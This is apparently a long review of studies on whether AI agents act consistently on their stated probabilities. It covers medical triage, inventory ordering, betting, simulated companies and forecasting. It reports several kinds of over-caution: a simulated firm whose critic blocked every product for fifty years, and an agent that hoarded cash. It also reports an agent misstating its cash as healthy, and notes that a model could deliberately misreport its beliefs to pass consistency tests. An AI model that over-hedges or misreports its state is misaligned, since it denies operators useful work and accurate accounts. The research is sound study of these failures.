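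In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that a patient needed emergency care, from a prompt that didn't mention costs. In another, it recommended what the patient should do. Seven versions of the second prompt stated how serious a missed emergency was compared with a needless referral, from a hundredth as serious to a hundred times as serious. If a missed emergency is ten times as serious, for example, the model should refer any patient whose probability is above 9%. The researchers found the cut-off that best explained each model's recommendations, given its own probabilities, and converted that cut-off back into a cost ratio.

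The study tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning. GPT-5.4 followed the stated cost ratios closely at every level. GPT-5-mini and the two DeepSeek V4 models followed them when they could reason before answering, but barely adjusted without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the most extreme ratios. A model told that a missed emergency is 100 times as serious as an unnecessary referral should refer patients whose chance of an emergency is above about 1%. If it acts as though the ratio were 20, it sends home patients whose chance is between about 1% and 5%.

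Both this study and RiskEval tested GPT-5-mini. Since it could follow stated costs in triage, its failure to abstain in RiskEval does not reflect a general inability to use them. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, because a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 also failed to adjust in RiskEval. The type of action may matter more. Referring a patient is an ordinary recommendation, while abstaining leaves a question unanswered, and Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep tendency to answer. An agent might therefore hedge well when hedging means taking an action, but badly when it means abstaining.

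The triage study also tried to explain why ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had recognised only 48% of clear emergencies in earlier research while wrongly referring about 10% of other patients. The service's documentation named GPT-5-mini as the underlying model. In the triage study, GPT-5-mini and the other models gave a patient who clearly needed emergency care a higher probability than one who did not at least 95% of the time. When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as costly as a needless referral, GPT-5-mini referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies without making more needless referrals.

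Much of the failure therefore looks like poor decision-making that a sentence about costs could have reduced. Poor decisions may not explain all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of needless referrals, and the researchers could not reproduce the service's exact settings.

When the prompt stated no costs, the models still answered as if missed emergencies were moderately to much more serious than needless referrals. The difference in weight varied with the model and with how long it reasoned. A hospital that leaves the costs out of the prompt therefore doesn't know how much the model is hedging, and the amount may change when the supplier updates the model.

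Stating the costs only partly solves the problem, because most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a hospital wants to refer patients whose true risk of needing emergency care is above 9%, but only 9% of the patients a model puts at 25% risk turn out to need it. If the model applied a 9% cut-off to its own estimates, it would refer far too many patients. The hospital would need to set the cut-off at an estimated 25%. Yamin and colleagues recommend finding this cut-off from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. Like recalibration, this works only while the pattern of the model's errors stays the same.

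### The same costs in different words

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether wording matters by writing matched prompts that put the same decision in different forms. One told the model to act if the probability was above 10%. Another said a missed event was nine times as costly as a false alarm. A third offered a bet that gained 9 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it did not. A risk-neutral agent should act in all three cases when the probability is above 10%. Other sets of prompts had thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33%.

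The cases came from screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small older model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Of the three models whose inferred cut-offs the researchers compared in detail, Terra's were closest to the instructions, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then Gemma's. Weaker models often used a higher probability cut-off when the decision was worded as a bet, while the wording made almost no difference for the strongest models.

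Smolin and Wilder note that reluctance to bet could be ordinary risk aversion rather than an error. But an operator who wants the same hedge every time still has a problem if rewording the prompt changes the hedge. They tested no threshold below 5%, so their results do not show whether even the best model would act correctly on a risk of 2% or less, as the clinic's reserve requires.

### Ordering when the odds are known

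The students in Schweitzer and Cachon's newsvendor experiments knew the odds of each level of demand but still ordered too close to mean demand, so their mistake was in deciding how much to order. Several studies have since given language models the same kind of task.

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B repeated rounds of an ordering task with feedback. The models tended to order too little when missed sales were the costlier error and too much when leftovers were. In both cases, they hedged too little against the costlier error. GPT-4 did worst, with deviations up to 70% larger than people's, while GPT-4o ordered almost optimally.

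In the earlier clinic example, the forecast is 100 packs and the best order is 126. An agent with such a bias that moves only a third of the way from the forecast to the best order would order 109 packs, which raises the expected cost from 35 to about 53.

Like Schweitzer and Cachon, Liu and colleagues included a version in which every possible order made a profit. The bias remained, so fear of a loss cannot fully explain it. It also remained when they gave the models the formula for the best order. They attribute the bias to the models' architecture, but the models' orders alone cannot establish that, and GPT-4o's good results show that not all language models have the bias.

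In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured the bias by how far a model's order moves from mean demand towards the best order, as a share of the full distance. They tested five models over 20 rounds and described the task in terms of either profits or losses. The models did not switch from avoiding risk to seeking it when the task was described in terms of losses, which is further evidence that attitudes to risk do not explain the orders. Only GPT-4.1 and a model labelled Gemini-2.5F-L overcame the pull towards the mean, but both did poorly in a game with four linked suppliers, where small changes in customers' demand can grow into large swings in orders further up the chain.

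Both studies also tested for *demand chasing*, which means moving each order towards the last round's demand. When demand in each round is independent, the last round's demand doesn't help predict the next, so a correlation between orders and previous demand suggests a mistake. Liu and colleagues found that models chased demand much more than people do. This resembles present-anchoring, for which the human experiments gave only weak evidence. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the models that stores and hospitals would use now.

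### Bets, searches and second thoughts

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that the actions of seven models, the strongest being GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often contradicted their stated confidence. The researchers asked each model how likely various future events were, then showed it the odds from a forecasting site and gave it $100 to bet. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely should bet against it if the market odds are 75%, because by their estimate it is overpriced. In a trial run with a fair coin, every model except Gemma 2 9B consistently bet on the right side.

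On real questions, no model bet in the direction its stated confidence implied more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet the wrong way. On average, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been.

The market price is evidence, so a sensible model would revise its belief after seeing it. That could explain smaller bets, but not easily bets in the opposite direction, because a model that moves from 60% part of the way to the market's 75% should still bet against the event. A model that adopted the market's figure completely would see no advantage on either side, so the direction of its bet would be arbitrary. But the prompt told the models to bet according to their own beliefs. They also bet in the same direction about 90% of the time when the researchers changed how much the models should value extra money, so chance alone does not explain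 the direction of the bets.

Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a reliable search tool, with instructions to use it only when unsure. No single confidence threshold for searching is correct, so the researchers checked only whether models searched more often when they were less sure. Most did, but the relationship was moderate, and for some models it was close to zero. When a user said an answer was wrong, GPT-4o was fairly good at defending answers it was confident in and giving up ones it doubted. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better at this than much smaller models.

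Across these tests, models' calibration was only weakly correlated with how consistently they acted (0.17 on average). Seven models are too few to measure this relationship precisely, but the result suggests that training a model to state accurate probabilities will not necessarily make it act on them.

### Evidence that changes the decision but not the probability

An agent can also become less cautious while its stated probability barely changes. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve models whether a stock would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give the client its best probabilistic prediction, search for more information, or say that the outcome was unpredictable.

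The models made a call 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% with two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of technical indicators. However, the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. When the panel was for a different company, they made a call 3.5% of the time.

Aggarwal ran a separate experiment on 24 events, using made-up figures, to test whether the models were responding to the information or to its appearance.

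| What the model saw | Share of calls made |
|---|---|
| A short panel | 24.5% |
| A full panel of real figures | 37.6% |
| The full panel with false technical indicators | 38.3% |
| The full panel with every figure false | 36.8% |

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, made a call 4% of the time with the short panel and 63% with the full one. Two OpenAI models and Gemma made calls almost regardless of the panel. Four other models never made a call, though the scoring program could not read most of the output from one of them.

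This experiment is weaker evidence about hedging than the triage study because the prompts stated no costs. Telling a client that a rise is 52% likely is arguably a fair answer to an unpredictable question. The full panel made calls at least 15 points away from 50% only 7.5% of the time. The calls were poor, with an average squared error of 0.281, against 0.250 for always saying 50%. When the models put the chance of a rise at 55% to 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time, so their beliefs were also inaccurate. The models usually agreed with each other, and there were only 40 cases, so an unusual period in the market may have contributed.

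When the models had to say first whether the question was knowable, they judged it unknowable 90% of the time with the full panel, and they almost never made a call after saying so. A paragraph of instructions along these lines cut calls from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long paragraph telling them to be thorough cut calls only to 47.6%.

Aggarwal also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 invented cases, most of them about subjects such as dice, coins and timers. Some cases included an impressive but unhelpful panel, and others included one that settled the question, so the model could not succeed by refusing whenever it saw a panel. After training, it made no calls on the original 40 stock questions. But the caution held only when the response format let the model reason before deciding. With a more rigid format, one version trained on slightly fewer cases made a call on all 48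 unknowable questions in a test.

Someone who monitors only an agent's stated probabilities would miss this kind of failure. A more detailed dashboard could lead the agent to stop holding back, even though its reported confidence rose by only a few points.

### Whether the stated probability drives the action

Most of these experiments judge a model's decision by the probability it reports. But the model might act on a different probability, so a choice that looks irrational could be rational. If GPT-5-mini reports 80% but acts as though it were 99.5% sure, the error may be in the reported 80% rather than in the decision.

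Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that does not require knowing what the model values. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If 30% reflects all the model's information about each patient, those 20 should have heart disease no more often than the other 80. If they do have it more often, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability does not. The test checks for *conditional independence*, which means that once we know the stated probability, knowing the action does not help us predict the outcome.

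The researchers ran GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. All 16 combinations failed the test, so the stated probabilities always left out some information about the diagnosis that the models' actions revealed. The failures were often small. Using the model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

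Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model that stated a higher probability of illness moved towards the actions that make more sense when the patient is ill. This clearly happened in nine combinations of model and case type, and only one, Llama 4 Scout on cases of childhood fever, clearly failed. Passing both tests shows only that the model acts as some reasonably rational agent with the stated belief would. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

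For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected a model's answers to 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then tried to infer a single hidden number from the answers that would predict them all, which worked well for the most capable models. They also tried predicting the other answers from one plainly stated probability. This kept more than 90% of the hidden number's predictive power for the best models, but much less for weak ones.

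So the objection is stronger against results from older and weaker models, such as the contradictory bets, than against results from the best models of late 2026. It also does not undermine RiskEval's finding that applying the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence improved their scores. That improvement means the stated confidence contained useful information, whether or not it was driving the models' choices.

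A model's stated probabilities can be on the wrong scale even when it ranks patients correctly and chooses consistently. For example, it may act at a stated probability of 20% when its instructions call for acting at 10%. Smolin and Wilder found that this mismatch is smaller in more capable models.

A probability that a model states in one conversation may also differ from the belief behind its decision in another, even if it answers honestly in both. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The triage study kept the two conversations apart so that stating a probability could not influence the decision. A tester who wants the belief behind a specific decision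 should ask in the same conversation, though asking before the decision may change what the model does.

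## How agents prepare for change over time

An agent can handle a single decision with stated costs and still fail to prepare for a change that is months away. Researchers study this with simulations in which an agent must save money, change its business or revise its forecasts before conditions change. An agent that seems poorly prepared may have been slow to update its beliefs or slow to act on them, or it may be hedging sensibly. Reversing which error costs more would help separate these explanations, because a hedge should then change direction.

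### A finance officer without a reserve

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent can close the books to get accurate accounts, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. Before choosing, it can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the bank balance or running a cash forecast. Economic conditions follow real data from 2015 to 2025 with the dates disguised. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

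The agent has to ask for money before it runs short, because funds arrive one to six months after a successful request. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when conditions turned from good to bad. Only 16% of the models' runs survived to the end, and five of the eleven models never did. Two finance professionals did the same job, and both survived.

| Who ran the finances | Runs survived | Average months lasted | Average money raised | Average peak cash |
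|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 131 | $207 million | $181 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | $92 million | $100 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | $62 million | $54 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | $26 million | $52 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | $2 million | $39 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 38 | nothing | $39 million |

Llama 3.3 70B raised no money, yet its cash peaked at about $39 million before it ran out. Good conditions alone could therefore produce a balance that looked like a reserve but was too small for the downturn.

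GPT-5.4's failure to hedge was a mistake, because raising money early had few drawbacks. The final score is five times the last year's revenue plus the remaining cash, minus a small charge for enquiries. Selling shares adds cash without interest payments and does not lower the score. Its main drawbacks are that it uses the month's one action and that each successful sale cuts the chance of the next by a quarter. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months, so it had plenty of unused actions. Even an agent that was 90% sure good conditions would last should have raised money early, since it would lose everything if it ran out of cash.

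The records of two failed runs suggest that beliefs were a large part of the problem. In the first month, GPT-5.4 correctly concluded that survival depended on slowing growth or raising capital soon. It then ran a cash forecast with the tool's default assumptions, which showed cash rising to $30.6 million, and dropped the concern. Much later, with $0.55 million left, it wrote that cash was "healthy at $6.3M", which was the previous month's figure. It also tried to avoid diluting shareholders, which the score does not penalize.

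Qwen3.5-397B ran seven cash forecasts in months 30 and 31 but never closed the books to check them against accurate accounts. It asked for money in month 33, when it had $261,000 left, which was almost certainly too late. GPT-5.4's company lost nearly $6 million in one of its last months, and at that rate a company would need about $35 million to survive the longest delay. Qwen had watched its cash fall for months, so it may also have been slow to act, but it kept trusting forecasts that cash would recover. Neither record shows an agent clearly predicting the downturn and then failing to prepare.

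Han and colleagues write that the human experts anticipated the downturn. But the researchers did not record anyone's probabilities, and the experts may have built a large reserve as a standing precaution. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, may not have built its reserve as a hedge. When it first asked for money, its stated reason was that the loan portfolio was shrinking and needed to grow. The benchmark measures whether a company had enough cash to survive, not why the agent held it.

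### Protecting cash too soon

An agent can also hold back too much. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and aiming to finish with as much cash as possible. Customers' tastes, competitors and the economy change along the way. Each model had three runs.

Claude Opus 4.7 began early on to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Its best run ended with $70,620, about 7% of its starting money. GPT-5.6 Sol took much larger risks. It went bankrupt around day 190 in two runs and finished the third with $11.3 million. Its average final cash across the three runs was about $3.8 million, more than 50 times Opus 4.7's best result. For an owner who cares about average final cash, Opus 4.7 seems to have over-hedged, though it may have cut back because it had good reason to expect further spending to fail.

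This benchmark has some of the data needed to find out, because every week the agents forecast their cash four weeks ahead. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts from the first four weeks to show that two of the strongest models predicted their cash much better than three weak ones. They did not check whether each agent's spending made sense given its own forecasts, which would help show whether an agent was slow to update its forecasts or slow to act on them.

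A simple program did better than any of the models. It kept prices, usage limits and product tiers fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers, adjusted capacity to recent use, and finished with $15.8 million. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator. Still, the result shows that an agent that keeps most of its policy the same in a changing market is not necessarily anchored on the present.

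### Naming the next technology and building something else

*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) contains the clearest apparent case of an action lagging behind a belief. A language model plays sixteen roles in a firm that must decide what to become in each of nine successive eras, from 1990 to 2040. In each era, three departments write memos, a critic called the Red Team criticizes the memos, and a board decides. A judge then scores the decision and records lessons for later eras. For the six eras in the past, the judge can compare the firm's choice with what happened.

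Ghosh ran the simulation four times, for a total of 24 historical eras. In all 24, the judge gave the firm a higher mark for recognising the coming shift than for choosing where to build, by an average of 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. In the first run's 1990 era, a memo identified hypertext and an index across networks, but the board chose a gateway for electronic mail. In 1996, a memo identified search ranking based on clicks, but the board chose an exchange for business documents. In 2014, a memo identified deep learning on graphics chips, but the board chose a service for moderating content. All three choices were close to what the firm already had.

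This looks like a fault because the firm was instructed to reinvent itself and to justify keeping its old business. But the instructions also required a first product that fewer than twenty people could build, which is a legitimate reason to stay close to existing skills. Naming an idea in a memo also doesn't show that the firm believes in it. Each of the three departments proposed two plans, so the board had six to consider. If it gave each a one-in-six chance of being right, betting on any one of them would be justified only if the payoff were more than six times that of a safe alternative.

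The marks are weak evidence of lag. Ghosh argues that the gap between the marks for recognizing a shift and for choosing a business would sometimes be negative if it were just noise. But a judge that always marks the choice more strictly would also produce a positive gap every time. In every run the judge was the same model as the players, and its training data already covered how history turned out. A memo's mention of hypertext in 1990 may therefore come from that data, and a board that ignored it may have been following the rule against using later knowledge. The later runs probably had access to the first run's records, and a human operator wrote one of the board decisions during a service outage.

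*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tests foresight more directly by letting agents that work with images and text simulate what would happen before they act. Some agents used the simulator less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of its predictions. Performance was often inconsistent, and it fell by up to 5% when agents could or had to use the simulator. The researchers trace the problem mainly to deciding when to simulate, interpreting the results and using them in later reasoning. An agent that ignores a simulator may be neglecting the future, or it may be right to avoid a tool it uses badly. Forecasting often doesn't guarantee success either, since Qwen3.5-397B made many optimistic cash forecasts and its company still failed.

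### A firm that never stopped testing

One of Ghosh's four firms became permanently cautious. In this run, the Red Team had its own continuing memory and set numerical conditions for stopping each project. For example, a project would stop if fewer than three of ten support managers confirmed having a recurring problem. The board adopted these conditions in every era and allowed no software development until a manual trial had met them. In fifty simulated years, the firm never built a product, and it treated the Web and machine learning only as options for later.

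Waiting has option value only if the agent might act on what it learns, so a firm that keeps testing without ever building gives up sales and gets little in return. Strict conditions can keep a firm from building even when each one seems reasonable. A good project with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing them all. A critic who counts the cost of bad projects but not the cost of rejecting good ones will tend to over-hedge. Ghosh recommends weighing the cost of inaction as well as the cost of error.

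The scoring rewarded this caution. The firm had the highest average mark in the historical eras, 66 out of 100, partly because it said little about the future and so showed few signs of hindsight. Avoiding hindsight was one of the five items in the mark. On the other four items combined, the firm came last, with 25.7 points out of 40 against 25.8 to 27.0 for the others. These differences are tiny, so the firm was probably no worse than the rest by the judge's standards.

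Ghosh attributes the firm's inaction to the strong critic, but other causes are possible. The firm recorded lessons only about how to test ideas, while the other firms also recorded lessons about markets. The same model instance made the board's decisions, wrote the briefings and scored the results. For future work, Ghosh proposes a run with the same setup but no Red Team, which would help isolate the critic's effect.

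### Forecasts that lag behind the news

Forecasting experiments can test for lagging beliefs without the complications of running a company. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, then released real news articles one simulated day at a time. The agents could revise any forecast until the event was due. They had no reason to lean toward a less harmful kind of error, because the scoring rule gives the best expected score to an agent that reports its true probabilities.

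GPT-5.5's top answer was correct for 24.8% of the questions when it updated its forecasts daily, and for 31.2% when it answered each question from scratch one day before the event was due. The agent may have done worse with daily updates because it held on to earlier forecasts. It may also have neglected some questions, since it had to choose which of hundreds of forecasts to revisit instead of considering each question separately.

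In a second, more direct test of anchoring, Goel and colleagues made every agent start from the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. Their score is 1 for a confident correct answer, 0 for no forecast and −1 for complete confidence in wrong answers. All five agents finished below 0, even though they could see that the inherited forecasts were scoring badly. With the same tools, all five had scored above 0 when they started from their own forecasts. This is good evidence of lagging beliefs, although the agents may again have left some bad forecasts unexamined.

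The anchor in this test is an old forecast, which may differ from present conditions. An agent that once predicted a change and keeps predicting it after contrary news is slow to update, but it is not biased toward present conditions. Keeping an old forecast can also help. When a search returned weak or stale evidence, agents with a memory of their earlier reasoning often kept a sound estimate, while those without one were more likely to overreact. Agents performed worse when the researchers removed their ability to store and retrieve notes.

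Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models with human forecasters on Metaculus. They paired questions with news items, 1,613 pairs in all, and measured how much each model's forecast changed after it read the news. The models often changed their forecasts less than the humans did. The best model matched the direction of the human change (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked only for the direction, the best result rose to 49%, so part of the difficulty was turning the news into a probability.

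This doesn't necessarily show a general bias toward old beliefs. The change in the human forecast covered everything since the question opened, whereas the model usually saw a single news item, so a smaller change by the model might have been right. When the researchers supplied all the news items in order, the two larger models matched the direction of the human change less often than before, and became more likely to change their forecasts when the human forecast had stayed the same. All the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current ones, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that companies would trust with important decisions.

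### Trusting a pattern that has ended

Larger models sometimes expect a pattern to continue after its cause has gone. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, an article from the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes three such forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the agent gave a 95% chance that the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between mid-October and the end of 2025, because the EU had amended them every two or three months that year. But the September amendment was a complete overhaul, timed to meet an October deadline. The agent noted that this might reduce the need for another amendment, then dismissed the point because a pause would contradict "established patterns". A second run also gave 95%, but the EU made no amendment in that period.

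In another case, the agent gave only a 25% chance that turnout in New York's mayoral election would reach 1.3 million, because it hadn't since 2001. Turnout was 2.2 million. The agent had noticed the long run of lower turnout but missed the reasons this race was different.

In the third case, the agent anchored on the recent trend instead of the current exchange rate. The Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. The peso then rose about 10% the day after an election and ended the year about 5% down. The agent had predicted too much movement, whereas anchoring on the current rate would have led it to predict too little. Expecting recent trends to continue could also lead a purchasing agent to order too little before demand rises or too much just before a boom ends.

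FutureSearch picked these cases from failed forecasts, so they can't show how common the problem is. FutureSearch says the opposite error was rarer but gives no counts. In a related paper, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues tested agents on 1,417 questions about late 2025. Human experts then reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts, which were either among its least accurate or among those that most trailed a stronger forecasting system, and found serious reasoning errors in 24. The types of error included relying too strictly on past frequencies and reaching a good forecast but then retreating to a more conservative one. The paper does not report how many of the 24 belonged to each type.

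Its two detailed cases are errors in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 expected too little change when it gave a 30% chance that a long-delayed Brazilian bill would pass. The bill passed twelve days before Brazil hosted a climate summit that made it a priority. The agent expected too much change when it took a Nigerian university union leader's threats at face value and gave a 72% chance that the union would call a new strike. The union reached an agreement instead.

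The stronger system was much more likely to consider why its own forecast might fail. This was among the three most prominent features in 38% of its explanations, compared with 10% of Opus 4.6's. Liptay and colleagues used another language model to rank the features, and they cannot show that this habit caused the better forecasts. But the habit would address the error in the Iran case, where the agent found the reason the pattern might end and then gave that reason almost no weight.

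### Too ready to change

If models had a general bias toward the present, they should often recommend leaving things as they are. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tested ten models as managers of simulated bank call centres, where they could change operations or keep them as they were. Each model made two attempts at each of 14 banks. At two of the banks, no available change reliably improved on current operations, but no model explicitly recommended keeping them.

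GPT-6 Luna's plans cost more than making no change in 43% of its runs. But readiness to change helped most models. Seven of the nine ranked models chose plans that saved, on average, 5% to 7% of the cost of making no change. The researchers had confirmed in advance that a beneficial change existed at the other twelve banks, so always proposing a change was a good policy on this test.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is an exception. In three quarters of its attempts, it submitted a plan that changed nothing, including three times out of four at the two banks where change did not help. Most of its unchanged plans were at banks where a change would have helped, so it did not reliably distinguish the two situations. The unchanged plans could reflect present-anchoring, but also excessive caution or a failure to produce a useful plan.

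The models might have made some unnecessary changes because they overestimated the benefits. All of them overestimated how much offering callbacks would cut the average wait, for example, predicting 1.1 to 5.4 seconds when the simulated effect was 0.2 seconds. But they also predicted that an AI voice agent would increase repeat calls about five times as much as it did, which should have made them less willing to adopt one. Overestimated benefits therefore cannot fully explain why the models made changes so readily.

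The experiment is limited evidence against present-anchoring. It tests whether models will change a current arrangement, not whether they will prepare for a later shift they expect. Only two banks rewarded keeping the current arrangement, and every bank gave the model an operational problem to address, which may have encouraged it to propose a change. Siddiqui and Perera keep their simulator private, so other researchers cannot yet check how much the results depend on its assumptions.

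### What reversing the costs would add

The table shows what evidence each source provides. None of these results comes from reversing the costs of error while keeping the forecast fixed.

| Evidence | Expectations on record | Actions with consequences | Reading that the evidence best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending company | Some written reasoning, no probabilities | Yes | A missing hedge, partly due to outdated beliefs |
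| Software company | Weekly cash forecasts | Yes | One possible case of over-hedging |
| Firm from 1990 to 2040 | Memos and a judge's marks | Yes, as the judge imagined them | A possible lag in action, and one over-cautious firm |
| Agents with a simulator | Simulated outcomes | Yes, in short tasks | Unused foresight, for unclear reasons |
| Daily news forecasts | Probabilities | No | Lagging beliefs |
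| Forecasts after a news item | Confidence before and after | No | Small models that update too little or at the wrong time |
| Forecasts of late 2025 | Probabilities and reasoning | No | Some misplaced trust in past patterns |
| Bank call centres | Forecasts of effects | Yes | Readiness to change, with one exception |

The forecasting studies can detect a lagging belief without a cost reversal, because a forecaster gains nothing by skewing the forecast in either direction. But their forecasters take no separate action that could lag behind the belief. The company simulations include actions but lack the comparison that could distinguish an anchored action from a hedge. The software company and the call centres come closest, since their researchers could still compare the agents' choices with the same agents' forecasts.

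In the lending simulation, a tester could make emergency loans cheap and instant, and make idle cash expensive. An agent that had kept a reserve as a hedge should then hold much less cash. An agent that kept the same balance before and after the change would not be responding to the costs, whatever reason it gave. To find out whether an agent lacked a reserve because of a bad forecast, the tester would also need to have it estimate the probability of a downturn before choosing how much money to raise.

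The evidence therefore doesn't establish a general bias toward the present. There is fairly good evidence from daily forecasting that agents' beliefs lag, but the evidence that their actions lag behind their beliefs comes mainly from Ghosh's four runs. In three of those runs the firm changed its business in every era, which is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for the status quo. The peso and strike forecasts predicted too much change, and most call-centre managers made changes too readily. If an agent stays too close to today's conditions, its operator should treat that as a fault of that agent on that task, and should not push every agent toward change.

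## Training agents to hedge well and checking the result

An operator whose agent hedges badly can retrain it or have a separate program make the final choice. Either way, the operator needs a way to judge decisions that does not depend on luck, because most sensible hedges turn out to be unnecessary.

### Why outcomes teach hedging poorly

Suppose the clinic's agent estimates a 1% chance that a patient will need the old drug, and being without it would now cost 200 more than having it. A needless reserve still costs 1. The expected cost is 0.99 with the reserve and 2.00 without it, so the agent should order it.

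Suppose a company trains the agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries actions and an algorithm makes the ones with good results more likely. The chance that no patient needs the drug in 50 simulated months is 0.99^50, or about 60%. If none does, reserves would cost 50 in total and going without would cost nothing, so the agent would learn to stop hedging.

More experience helps, but slowly. Over 300 months, at least one patient will probably need the drug, but if only one does, keeping a reserve still costs more (299) than going without (200).

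| Months of experience | Chance that nobody needs the drug | Chance that going without looks cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 19.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.9% |

The trainer can avoid this problem by scoring each choice by its expected cost. Ordering the reserve then scores −0.99 and going without scores −2.00 every month, whatever happens to the patients. But the trainer needs a probability to calculate these scores, and if that probability is wrong, the agent will consistently learn the wrong hedge. The trainer therefore still needs outcomes, mainly to correct forecasts.

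A trainer with a simulator can also make the rare event more common. If patients need the drug in 20% of simulated months, the chance of seeing no such month in 50 falls to about 0.001%. To match the real rate of 1%, the trainer then has to multiply the weight of each month when the drug is needed by 0.05 and the weight of each other month by about 1.24. Without that correction, the agent would prepare for a 20% risk and over-hedge in the real clinic.

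### Training a model to act on its own belief

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, the October 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, trains models on the choice itself. The researchers turned ten records from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, into short written cases. A model first estimated the probability of the event five times from the case alone, and the researchers used the average as its reference belief. In a fresh conversation, the model read the same case with costs added, then gave a probability and chose between two actions.

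Five pairs of costs set the threshold for acting at 91%, 83%, 50%, 17% or 9%. The researchers expressed each pair in eight wordings, two for each of four payoff structures:

- paying for protection, such as an intervention or an insurance policy
- staking money on the event, in a bet or a trading contract
- choosing between a sure payment and a larger one that depends on the event
- comparing the two errors, or the two correct choices, by a bare ratio.

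The evidence and the correct threshold stayed the same across all eight wordings. Each prompt was run twice, giving 16,000 decisions for each way of prompting a model.

The study measures two faults separately. *Belief shift* is the average gap between the reference belief and the probability the model reports with its decision. Costs are not evidence about the event, so this gap should be no larger than the researchers' estimate of the random variation in the model's answers. *Action against stated belief* is the share of choices that break the threshold rule, given the probability stated in the same answer.

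Suppose a model estimates that a student has a 5% chance of dropping out. It is then told that missing a dropout is ten times as bad as giving needless support, so it should offer support only if the chance is above a threshold of 9%. If it now reports 15% and offers support, its action fits the probability it reports, but it has over-hedged by counting the harm of a missed dropout twice, once in the probability and once in the threshold. If it still reports 5% but offers support anyway, its action contradicts that probability. The wrong choice is the same in both cases, so a tester who looked only at choices could not tell which fault to fix.

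The researchers used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example paired the model's own reference belief with the action that the threshold rule gives for that belief. They never used the real outcome as a target, so training did not penalize good choices that turned out badly by chance. Some examples contained only the probability and the action, and others also included the reasoning. The researchers kept five datasets out of training entirely, and each training run also left out two of the eight wordings.

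The six models came from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, and the largest had 12 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Actions against stated belief, short answers | A quarter to a half of choices | Lower for every model, but still 16% to 43% on new payoff structures |
| Actions against stated belief, with reasoning, three strongest models | 5% to 8% | Under 2% on familiar wordings |
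| Belief shift beyond random variation, short answers | 16 to 24 points | 2 to 12 points |
| Correctly judging which costs are missing, short answers | 11% to 43% of cases | 85% to 99.7% |

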